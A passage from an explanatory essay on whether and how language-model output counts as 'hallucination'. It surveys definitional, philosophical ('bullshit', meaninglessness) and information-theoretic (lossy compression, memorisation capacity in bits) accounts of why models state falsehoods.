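Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) adds the example of a text that describes a tourist attraction as "close" when it is 10 kilometres away. These cases show that the line between true and false is sometimes unclear, which is equally a problem for anyone judging a human weather forecaster or travel writer. They don't cast doubt on clear cases, such as the claim that Fosse won the prize.

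True statements that mislead are harder to classify. In Reiter's example, a basketball report states that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Both numbers are right, but Thomas played for the other team. Reiter would count anything that leads readers to a false belief as a hallucination. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether C(y) includes the implied claim that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Liu and colleagues leave that choice to whoever designs the test.

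The formal condition can also miss contradictions. Reiter describes a medical summary that says the patient has no family history of bowel issues and also says the patient's father had colon cancer. At least one of these statements is false. But if W is a record that doesn't mention the family, each statement taken alone is "unknown", and the condition isn't met. To catch the contradiction, an evaluator would have to score the two statements as one claim.

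Hedged statements cause a different problem. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", and they exclude it from their definition unless the model says something testable, such as "X is 70% likely". Even then, a single outcome can't show that 70% was wrong, so one has to test calibration over many such statements. If hedged statements were always excluded, a model could avoid every charge of hallucination by adding "probably". Ignoring the hedge and judging the claim as if it were unhedged is no better. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), the usual tests of correctness treat a confident error the same as one made with suitable uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues also describe hallucination as a model "confidently" giving an untrue answer, but their one-line definition doesn't mention confidence.

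Open-ended use is the hardest case, because there may be no complete reference to compare the output with. Van Deemter considers treating everything that shaped the answer, including the training text, as the input. That input would contradict itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so no output could fail the standard. Liu and colleagues recommend a limited, dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. An evaluator can then check whether an output is consistent with the snapshot, which is not quite the same as checking whether it is true.

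That solution classifies "14 March" as unknown rather than as a hallucination, because no snapshot of Wikipedia includes Mirela Tosk, yet the invented birthday is a typical hallucination. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) classifies unverifiable statements as hallucinations, which includes the birthday but also true statements that nobody can look up. OpenAI's definition correctly counts the date as a hallucination because it is false, whether or not anyone has published the real one, but an evaluator can't apply the definition without finding out when she was born. This difficulty is compatible with the failure view, since a claim can be false before anyone can check it.

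### False claims and wrong beliefs

Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. A model may have a wrong picture of the world, have the right picture but choose a bad plan, or be uncertain but sound confident because training rewarded confidence. They reserve "hallucination" for the first, which they also describe as incorrect beliefs about the reference world.

Their formal condition doesn't enforce this restriction, because it applies only to the claims in the output. Suppose a model has stored the fact that Fosse won the 2023 prize but names Murakami because its training rewarded answers that sound exciting. The claim is false under W and P, so the answer is a hallucination by the formula, although the model's information was correct. Liu and colleagues accept this result elsewhere in the paper, where they write that a model could have an excellent internal world model and still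 hallucinate by making overconfident statements, while a model with a poor one could avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

They could resolve the conflict by dropping the reference to beliefs, so that hallucination would mean a false claim relative to W and P. That keeps the definition easy to apply, but it no longer distinguishes a model that lacks the truth from one that has it and states something else. Alternatively, they could add a condition about what the model has stored. Evaluators would then have to look inside the model, or at least question it in several ways, before calling anything a hallucination. This would give up part of the failure view's main attraction, which is that people can apply it without a theory of how models work.

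### Whether the standard is only in the reader

Defenders of the all-output view can accept most of this and use it against the failure view. If an evaluator can turn the reply about Sherlock Holmes into a hallucination by changing W, without any change in the model, then the difference comes from the evaluator. Glassner's and Weinberger's objection that the model does nothing different when it is right would still stand. In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly attributes hallucinations to language models' inability to distinguish true statements from false ones.

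Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) put the point most strongly in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a model works only with relations among words and so cannot detect when it has gone from completing a pattern to stating a falsehood. Rathkopf also grants that error depends partly on how people interpret an output. An AI-generated picture of a cat misrepresents its subject if the viewer takes it for a photograph of a particular cat, but it still accurately shows what cats look like.

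The reply is right that somebody outside the model has to choose the standard, but it doesn't follow that they also choose the result. Once a user has asked who won the 2023 prize, Fosse is the right answer whatever the user believes. The choice of standard is also rarely arbitrary, because the question usually settles it. When nobody has asked anything, the failure view can't always classify the output. If a base model continues a stray line that could come from a newspaper or a novel, there may be no fact about which W applies, and so none about whether the continuation is a hallucination. The view therefore fits assistants better than base models, much as Karpathy's post did.

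Ackermann and Emanuilov disagree with OpenAI about what causes hallucinations and how to stop them, but they still apply the word to unfounded answers, not to all output. In their account, hallucinations arise where the training text is sparse or incoherent and the model fills the gap with fiction.

A defender of the all-output view could also state it as a standard. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) argues that a model fails when it presents unsupported content as if evidence supported it, not when it generates that content. In one experiment, Hintsanen gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no accompanying evidence and counted every answer except an abstention as a hallucination, even if it was true. By this measure, all three models hallucinated on every question when they weren't instructed to abstain, but GPT-4o's rate fell to zero when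 it was.

The 100% result matches the all-output view, but it arises because the standard requires evidence in the prompt and the prompt contained none. If the prompt had contained a document naming Paris as the capital of France, the answer "Paris" would have passed. Anyone who calls all model output hallucination on these grounds is holding all of it to a very strict standard, and has to explain why a correct answer about the capital of France should have to meet it.

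## The view that models are indifferent to truth

A third group of writers would not call any of a model's output hallucination, whether true or false. On this indifference view, people hallucinate when their normal grasp of the world fails, but a language model has no concern with the world to begin with. The best-known case for this view is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024), in which three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argue that "bullshit" is the accurate word for everything ChatGPT writes, including the parts that are true.

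### Frankfurt's bullshitter

Hicks and colleagues take the word "bullshit" from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay "On Bullshit" first appeared in 1986. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care about it. Hicks and colleagues give the examples of a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading and a politician who says whatever will sound good to voters. Some of what these people say may be true, which helps make it convincing. Frankfurt adds, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter does conceal one thing, "his enterprise". The student, for example, pretends to be reporting what the book says but is trying to get through the class.

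The argument about ChatGPT has four steps:

1. Lying and hallucinating both involve some concern with truth. A liar wants to hide it, and someone who hallucinates is using a capacity that normally represents the world.
2. Developers build language models to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it, not to represent the world.
3. A false output is therefore neither a lie nor a failed attempt to represent the world.
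4. Text produced without concern for truth is bullshit. A model produces its true sentences in the same way as its false ones, so they are bullshit too.

In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the same philosophers illustrate the first step with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. His eyesight is usually reliable, but this time it has failed. They argue that ChatGPT was never trying to represent the world, so nothing comparable fails when it writes a falsehood. They also reject "confabulation", the psychologists' word for filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive, because it suggests that a model does something different when it errs.

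### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if it is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit if it is not.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. Any intentions it does have reflect what its makers designed it to do, which is to write convincingly. The paper acknowledges that a lack of intentions isn't enough by itself, because a rock has none either, but replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like assertions.

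That answer doesn't exclude a talking thermometer that announces "It is 19 degrees". The thermometer has no intentions and its sentence looks like an assertion, but few people would call it bullshit, because the temperature determines what the thermometer says. Hicks and colleagues could reply that engineers designed it to report the temperature. Their argument then depends on what developers design language models to do, and the absence of intentions adds little.

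The hard version treats ChatGPT as having something like intentions. Training keeps changes that improve a model's performance, and some philosophers hold that this kind of selection gives a thing a function. Hicks and colleagues take ChatGPT's function to be imitating human speech. Doing that well requires seeming like a speaker with beliefs and purposes, so ChatGPT misleads people about what it is doing. They concede that this version relies on controversial views about minds. Even without it, they call ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" because its users often have the relevant intentions, such as a student who submits a generated essay.

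Critics object that, on this account, an assistant's report of a real flaw in a philosopher's draft is bullshit to the same degree as an invented reference. Hicks and colleagues accept this and advise people to be wary of relying on any of the output. Their term therefore has the same drawback as "hallucination" when that word is applied to all output, because neither helps a reader decide which answers to trust.

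### The claim that models do not represent propositions

*Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophy paper, compares models with bullshitters but finds an important difference. Bullshitters understand what truth is and could speak truthfully if they wanted to. A model, the paper argues, has no concept of truth to disregard. (The paper keeps the word "hallucination" for false statements, but only because it is customary.)

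The paper's argument concerns propositions, which are the claims that sentences express. "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation express the same proposition, and only the proposition is true or false. The paper argues that to write only truths, a model would have to represent truth, and so would have to represent propositions. But models represent tokens, it argues, so truth can't constrain what they write, however accurate the training text is.

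The paper sets a demanding standard for representing a proposition. The model must have a separate unit for it, with a truth value, that developers can find and change without disturbing the others. The unit must also have some link to a verifiable state of affairs. The paper's evidence that models lack such units includes an experiment in which correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek" made it less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

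This is good evidence that models don't store facts in separate compartments, but it doesn't show that they store no facts, or that stored facts have no influence on the output. According to the paper itself, models represent simple propositions in a form spread over many vectors (lists of numbers). A fact stored this way would be hard to correct without disturbing others, but the model could still use it.

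In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models do have internal states that can be true or false of the world. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could tell from the model's internal numbers whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered those numbers, the model's choice of moves changed. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), Reynolds cautions that Othello is an especially favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while text about the world leaves out many facts.

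*Language Without Propositions* also draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret a speaker as having beliefs only if we can read most of those beliefs as true. The paper contends that models fail this test because falsehoods are so pervasive in their output. But the philosopher David Chalmers, whom the paper is answering, observes that AI systems give consistently correct answers on many subjects and people make many mistakes too. The paper replies that a person's mistakes occur within a system of beliefs that the person can justify, while a model generates everything from one statistical mechanism. This reply returns to the claim about a single process, so the argument no longer depends on how often models are wrong.

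### The claim that the output has no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a sentence has meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, which language models lack. If so, a model's sentences are neither true nor false, so strictly speaking it can't state a falsehood.

Their example for the first premise is a woman named Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, even though her listeners naturally take her to mean the equipment. Her intention must therefore have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. The argument extends to words in general, because nothing in a string of letters determines which language's conventions apply to it.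 For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but can be about the trunk of a car in Britain.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by arguing that a model turns text into numbered tokens and learns only how they follow one another. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing inside it marks its data as language. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment, but this is true only at the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer then updates a token's vector using the words around it, so the vectors for the two meanings can differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still say that people could interpret the updated vectors in countless ways.

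Some philosophers reply that speakers can inherit a word's meaning from other people's use of it. Someone who has read only one mistaken web page about the mathematician Peano can still refer to Peano, because other people have used the name for him. Perhaps a model inherits meaning from its training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

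They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs, so the outputs don't depend on what the words mean. But speakers of English* would presumably also write mostly what they believed to be true. If the new meanings made different sentences true, they would write different sentences, and the statistics would change. If the same sentences stayed true, a model would be as reliable in English* as in English. The thought experiment may show that statistics don't determine what words mean, but it doesn't show that the facts have no effect on the text.

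Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the output can still be useful. They compare it to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out a sentence. Readers give the trail an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They do the same with a chatbot's answers, and often gain knowledge that way. On this reading, "The capital of France is Paris" is true and the invented birthday is almost certainly false. The failure view's distinction therefore still holds if "false" is replaced with "false on the natural reading".

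### Falsehoods as guesses

Scott Alexander makes a milder proposal in Astral Codex Ten. He compares the model to a student taking a test that scores a wrong answer the same as a blank. The student has nothing to lose by guessing, and Alexander says training puts models in the same position. *Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post about his article, treats "shameless guesses" and "bullshit" as synonyms.

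A student who guesses the date of a battle hopes to be right, because correct answers earn marks, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't mind being wrong as long as the audience is impressed. People also guess when they don't know the answer. In this sense "14 March" is a guess and "Paris" isn't, so Alexander's word "guess" separates two outputs that Hicks and colleagues group together. The guess is shameless because the model doesn't mark it as a guess.

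Readers of the post pointed out that the comparison with a test fits post-training better than pretraining. In pretraining, the loss depends on the model's probabilities, so there is no single answer to mark. In post-training, developers can decide how much to penalize a wrong answer. One reader, who sets zoology exams, gives 1 point for a correct answer and takes off 0.3 for a wrong one. A student with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) points on average by guessing, which is positive only when *p* is above about 0.23. A student choosing blindly among five options has a 0.2 chance of being right, and so would do better to leave the question blank.

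### Whether a model is right only by accident

Hicks and colleagues write that where ChatGPT tracks truth, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally". This could suggest that a model is right only by accident, although they accept that it may do better than chance. One way to test the suggestion comes from Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), which argues that a true belief is knowledge only if it tracks the truth. This requires, among other things, that the person wouldn't have held the belief if it had been false. The corresponding condition for a model is that its output would have been different if the fact had been different.

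The earlier example of a move to Lyon shows that "Paris" meets this condition, but only for changes early enough to reach the training text. If France moved its capital tomorrow, an existing model without a search tool would keep answering "Paris" until someone retrained it.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a correct answer about it would be an accident. Tracking is a matter of degree, though, and a birthday that appears only once falls between that case and the Paris example. Suppose one local newspaper in the training text gives Mirela Tosk's birthday as 22 March, and the model assigns that date a probability of 0.02 and every other date about 0.0027. (These numbers are invented.) Had she been born on 5 July, the newspaper would have printed that date and the extra probability would have gone to it. The distribution therefore tracks the fact weakly, yet a date sampled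 from it would be wrong 98 times in 100.

Reynolds's paper, from August 2026, develops a graded account of this sort. It uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick did, for any regular pattern of support that leads a system to get things right. An output is "answerable" to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. Reynolds distinguishes two forms:

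- Derivative answerability comes from the past. People who wrote the training text had already checked and corrected claims against the world, and the effects of those corrections survive in the model.
- Live answerability requires a current route by which a new mismatch can affect the output, such as a web search, a measurement or a failed software test.

"Paris" has derivative answerability, but not merely because it appears in the training text. A large body of propaganda can shape a model as strongly as a scientific literature does, but its writers corrected it to please an audience or a party, so the model inherits no corrections towards the truth from it.

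A live route doesn't guarantee that a system will correct itself either. The mismatch has to reach the system, and a check that doesn't repeat the model's own error has to detect it. The mismatch also has to be specific enough to act on, and acting on it has to improve the output. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer whose monitor correctly reports a fault while everyone ignores the alert.

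On this account, a model that invents a birthday lacks a route from the fact to the output, and the remedy is, in Reynolds's words, "a route, not a better attitude". This leads to predictions that don't follow from the charge of indifference. For instance, giving a medical assistant access to documents should help much more with questions about published guidelines than with questions that require measuring something in a particular patient. Helping equally with both would count against the account. Reynolds describes how to run such a test but hasn't yet tried it on real systems.

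### What training rewards

Defenders of language models answer the charge of indifference by pointing out that most of the training text is about the real world and that later training rewards correct answers. *Language Without Propositions* quotes a passage in which Chalmers makes both points and suggests that the best possible prediction of the next word may require mostly true beliefs.

The paper answers that the most probable statement can be false. It cites research which found that large collections of text contain the myth that people use only 10% of their brains much more often than its correction. A model that simply followed frequency would repeat the myth. The link between facts and what people write shows that "Paris" isn't an accident, but it doesn't show that anything in pretraining favours truth over popular error.

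The point about later training is stronger, though human raters may reward flattery and confidence as well as accuracy. Reynolds contrasts their approval with rewards from a proof checker or a program's tests. With these rewards, an error changes the model's weights because it is an error, not because somebody disliked it. This correction stops when training ends. Learning arithmetic from a checker, for example, doesn't enable a model to determine whether today's sales figure is right.

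Rewarding models for correct answers also creates a problem for the argument for hard bullshit. Hicks and colleagues say that ChatGPT has the function of imitating people because training selected it for doing so. By the same reasoning, a model that training selected for correct answers should have the function of answering correctly, at least on the kinds of question that the rewards covered. They could deny that selection creates functions, but they would then lose their main argument for the hard version. Whichever theory of function is right, they need a reason to count one kind of selection and ignore the other.

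### The dispute without the word

Some of this disagreement is about the word "hallucination" and not about language models. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. In an example he borrows from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, although they agree about how both moved.

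Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state a disagreement. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal, except in rare cases where the language has no other words for the issue. A variant replaces the word with a new word for each of its meanings. The table applies it to "hallucination", assuming that Tosk's real birthday is 22 March.

| Meaning | "The capital of France is Paris" | "Mirela Tosk's birthday is 14 March" |
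|---|---|---|
| Hallucination₁: text generated without a check against the world | yes | yes |
| Hallucination₂: text that is false by the standard the question sets | no | yes |
| Hallucination₃: a perceptual experience of something that isn't there | no | no |

A defender of any of the three views could accept all six answers, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye would want "false on its natural reading" in the second row. To that extent, the question of whether all output is hallucination is like the question about the squirrel.

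Chalmers adds that the choice of a word can still matter when the word has strong associations or practical consequences, as "torture" does. Hicks and colleagues defend "bullshit" partly on these grounds. They think "hallucination" gives people a wrong picture of the technology, encourages them to treat chatbots as human, and shifts blame from the companies and users to the program. *Worth Reading* likewise suggests that the word suits AI companies because people aren't usually responsible for their hallucinations. Surveys or experiments could test these claims about the word's effect on the public, but neither source offers such evidence.

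Banning "hallucination", and "bullshit" along with it, leaves several questions on which the parties still disagree or on which their arguments depend:

1. Does a model do the same kind of internal computation when it is right as when it is wrong?
2. How much of what the training text records about the world survives in the weights?
3. Can a model have the correct answer stored and still give a wrong one?
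4. Do human perception and memory differ in kind from a model's way of generating text?
5. Does a text generator have a job that it can fail at, and can training give it one?
6. Is it possible to eliminate false statements, and if not, how rare can they become?

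## Language models as lossy compression of their training text

A large model's training text takes up thousands of times more space than the model, so the weights can't hold most of it. Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a way to measure how much they do hold. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

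### Predicting text and compressing it

A compression program saves space by giving short codes to common items and long codes to rare ones. The ideal code for an item with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long. In the invented example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "14 March" a probability of 0.003, so their ideal codes are 0.07 and 8.4 bits long, respectively.

No program can write down 0.07 of a bit, but a method called arithmetic coding gets round this by turning a whole text into a single number. It takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. The final interval is as wide as the probability of the whole text, so the code length is about

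−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions, see where the number falls at each step, and recover the text exactly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, notes that the amount of compression depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts the text.

This sum is the pretraining loss, apart from the base of the logarithm. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude that developers already train language models to compress as much as possible. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. But decoding the file also requires the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes, so the file and model together are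 about 140 times the size of the original.

This kind of compression is lossless because the compressed file stores whatever the model fails to predict. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a two-part code, in which the weights hold the regularities in the text and the second part holds everything else.

A chatbot has the weights without the leftover code. For Mirela Tosk's birthday, it lacks the roughly 8.5 bits needed to specify the date. Sampling is equivalent to running the decoder on random bits in place of the missing ones, so it produces a random date. For the capital of France, almost no bits are missing, so sampling nearly always produces Paris.

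### Chiang's blurry JPEG

The best-known account of language models as lossy compression is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), which begins with a photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three rooms 14.13. To save space, the copier had stored a single image for regions it classed as similar, including the three labels. The wrong labels were sharp, so the workers didn't get the warning that a blurred label would have given them.

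Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose internet access and wants to keep a copy of the web on a server with 1% of the necessary space. The copy can't keep exact wording, so it stores statistical regularities and answers questions with the gist. He thinks ChatGPT is much like this, and its hallucinations are "compression artifacts", like the copier's labels. If 99% of the original is gone, we should expect much of the output to be invented. Programs that decompress images often fill a gap by averaging the pixels around it, and Chiang argues that a language model fills gaps in a similar way.

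The compression analogy seems to favour the view that all output is hallucination. The model has to reconstruct even its correct answers, since none of them is a stored sentence. This fits Karpathy's "hazy recollection" and Kambhampati's approximate retrieval. Chiang himself, though, uses "hallucinations" for wrong answers, and he distinguishes fabrication from acceptable blurriness, which restates information in other words. In 2023 he thought it unclear whether engineers could remove the fabrication and keep the blurriness.

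*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of language models as lossy compression. Lossy compression drops information that isn't needed for some purpose, as an MP3 file drops sounds that people can't hear. Conklin and colleagues followed an open model with 7 billion parameters through pretraining. Its hidden states first gained information about the text, then gradually lost information that didn't help predict what came next.

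Which facts a model loses depends on what its training rewards. Knowing the capital of France helps it predict many sentences, so it is more likely to keep that fact than a birthday that helps it predict one sentence in a local newspaper.

### Measuring capacity in bits

To measure how much a model can store, researchers train it on material that it can't work out by reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Most of these details were random, and a model could only get the random ones right by storing them. Excluding names, the facts about each person contained 47.6 bits of information.

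They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters and added up the loss on the words that carried facts, ignoring filler such as "received mentorship and guidance from". A lower loss meant the weights stored more bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also use the facts to answer questions, so they hadn't just memorised the sentences.

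These conditions were favourable because the text contained little except facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2, because the models learned which text was worth storing.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random sequences instead of biographies in *How much do language models memorize?* Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits. They calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequences with the trained model's help, and counted the saving as memorised information. The total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they added.

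They then repeated the experiment with real web text. As the dataset grew, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. After that, they retained less about individual passages and became better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation is that a full model has to share information between passages, which pushes it towards general patterns. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training text word for word about as often as unseen passages, so a match doesn't prove that a model had stored the passage.

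The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits seems to come largely from the difference in measurement method. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied both methods to the same models, and at ordinary precision the Morris method gave readings 1.5 to 2.1 times higher. The Morris method also counts information about a person beyond the six attributes in the biographies.

Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, stored up to 2.00 bits per parameter and might store more with longer training. Two bits per parameter is reasonable for rough estimates, but it comes from models far smaller than today's leading systems.

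### The cost of one birthday

A model with 8 billion parameters holds 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter, and 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it has one bit of storage for about every 940 tokens.

A token is roughly four characters of English, so the training text would fill about 60 terabytes, or 30,000 times the 2 gigabytes. If Chinchilla compressed all of it as well as it compressed Wikipedia, the result would still take up 5 terabytes. Chiang's imaginary server had 1% of the space it needed, whereas 2 gigabytes is about 0.003% of 60 terabytes.

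The compression ratio exaggerates how many facts a model must lose, because web text is repetitive and much of it isn't factual. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters could store that much if its training repeated the facts often enough.

A birthday without the year takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and storing it also requires recording whose birthday it is. Allen-Zhu and Li drew names from 160 million possible combinations, so specifying which names belong to real entries takes about log₂(160 million ÷ number of people) bits per person. That is 14 bits for 10,000 people and 4 bits for 10 million. Other facts about a person can share the same stored name, but if the birthday is the only fact, the total is between about 12 and 23 bits.

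At 25 bits each, 640 million birthdays would fit in 16 billion bits, so a lack of space alone doesn't explain why a model doesn't know Mirela Tosk's. Her birthday shares that space with everything else in the training text, and it was mentioned only once, in a newspaper, while even 100 appearances gave only half the full storage rate.

### From limited memory to confident errors

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, calculates the lowest error rate possible with a given amount of memory. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, use it to separate facts that a model never saw from facts that it saw but stored badly. They imagine *N* questions, each with *K* equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to *M* of them, has *B* bits of memory, and then has to answer questions drawn at random from all *N*. They prove that

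error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The function δ gives the lowest error rate that a learner with B/M bits per fact can achieve on the facts it saw. The second half of the formula covers the unseen facts, on which the learner can only guess. With ten possible answers, perfect storage takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. The table shows what happens as a learner spreads 160 bits over more and more facts, out of 5,000 questions.

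| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on seen facts | Lowest error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the learner sees more facts, it gets more of them wrong, but its overall error rate falls slightly because a poor memory of a fact is better than none. A learner that could choose what to keep might store 48 facts well and guess the rest, so more data needn't harm it. Regularities also help, because if each stored fact lets the learner answer ten questions, the same 160 bits cover many more questions.

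The formula leaves out the memory needed to record which questions the learner has seen, so real limits are tighter. It also assumes that the answers are random, which few real facts are. But Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained adapters for existing models to link invented names to random digits. As the number of names grew, the error rate on the trained names rose towards 90%, the rate for pure guessing. Larger adapters delayed the rise. One model began to fail on reworded questions before direct ones, so a fact can be stored well enough to answer one wording of a question but not another.

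Limited memory explains why a model makes errors, but not why it makes them confidently. The model could instead forget some facts, or become less sure of all of them. Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that neither is the best use of memory under certain assumptions. In their setup, a small random subset of a vast number of plausible claims is true. A system gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1, and its mistakes incur a logarithmic penalty like the pretraining loss.

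The best system gives every true claim the same high score. It also gives that score to a fraction *q* of the false claims, and gives the rest zero. The fraction depends only on memory:

bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

Similarly, a doorman whose guest list contains only initials lets in every guest, along with any stranger who shares a guest's initials. Longer entries would keep out more strangers but take up more paper.

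Suppose a system stores birthdays for 10 million people, with 160 million possible names and 365 possible dates. That makes 58.4 billion possible claims, of which 10 million are true. With 10 bits per fact, the system accepts about 1 in 1,000 false claims, or roughly 57 million, as confidently as the true ones. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that excludes these false claims excludes the true ones too. With the same memory, a system can accept fewer false claims only by rejecting more true ones.

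Guo and Li tested this by training very small models to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The models gave some unlisted strings the same high scores as listed ones, and their use of memory came within about 12% of the theoretical optimum. Adapters trained on real book numbers (ISBNs) also came close to the optimum.

The theorem gives the all-output view some support. The sentences about Paris and 14 March came from very different distributions, but in the theorem some falsehoods have exactly the same score as the truths, so nobody could separate them by confidence alone. But the best system accepts every truth and rejects nearly every falsehood, which would be very unlikely if its scores were unrelated to the facts. Guo and Li therefore use "hallucination" only for the false claims that it accepts. Their result is about judging random claims, not writing answers, so it doesn't show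 how often a chatbot makes this kind of error.

### Which facts survive

People write about some facts far more often than others, and this largely determines which ones a model keeps. Pan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts. They failed to learn facts that appeared below a certain frequency, even after many exposures, and this threshold was lower for larger models. Pan and colleagues' theory also predicts that models learn grammar before facts, because grammar helps with every sentence. A model can therefore retain the form of an answer without its content, as with Mirela Tosk's invented birthday.

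Researchers see losses in the same order when they reduce the precision of a model's weights to save space. In *Linger and Lose*, models with very low-precision weights lost much of what they had stored about individuals but kept the sentence templates almost intact. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models with reduced precision still write rare words they can no longer define.

The pattern also appears in full-sized models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes asking successive models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges.

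Li then tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. We should expect this if a fact such as a founding date takes up a fixed number of bits, while better training can teach a skill in less space. Li scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so the scores may understate what cautious models know.

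### Whether an exact answer is still a reconstruction

Lossless compression can reconstruct a document without losing anything. A ZIP file stores the document as codes, and the computer rebuilds the exact original from them. A defender of the all-output view could accept that some facts survive in a language model but object that the model still has to reconstruct them. If "reconstruct" only means that a computation produces the text, this doesn't imply that anything is missing.

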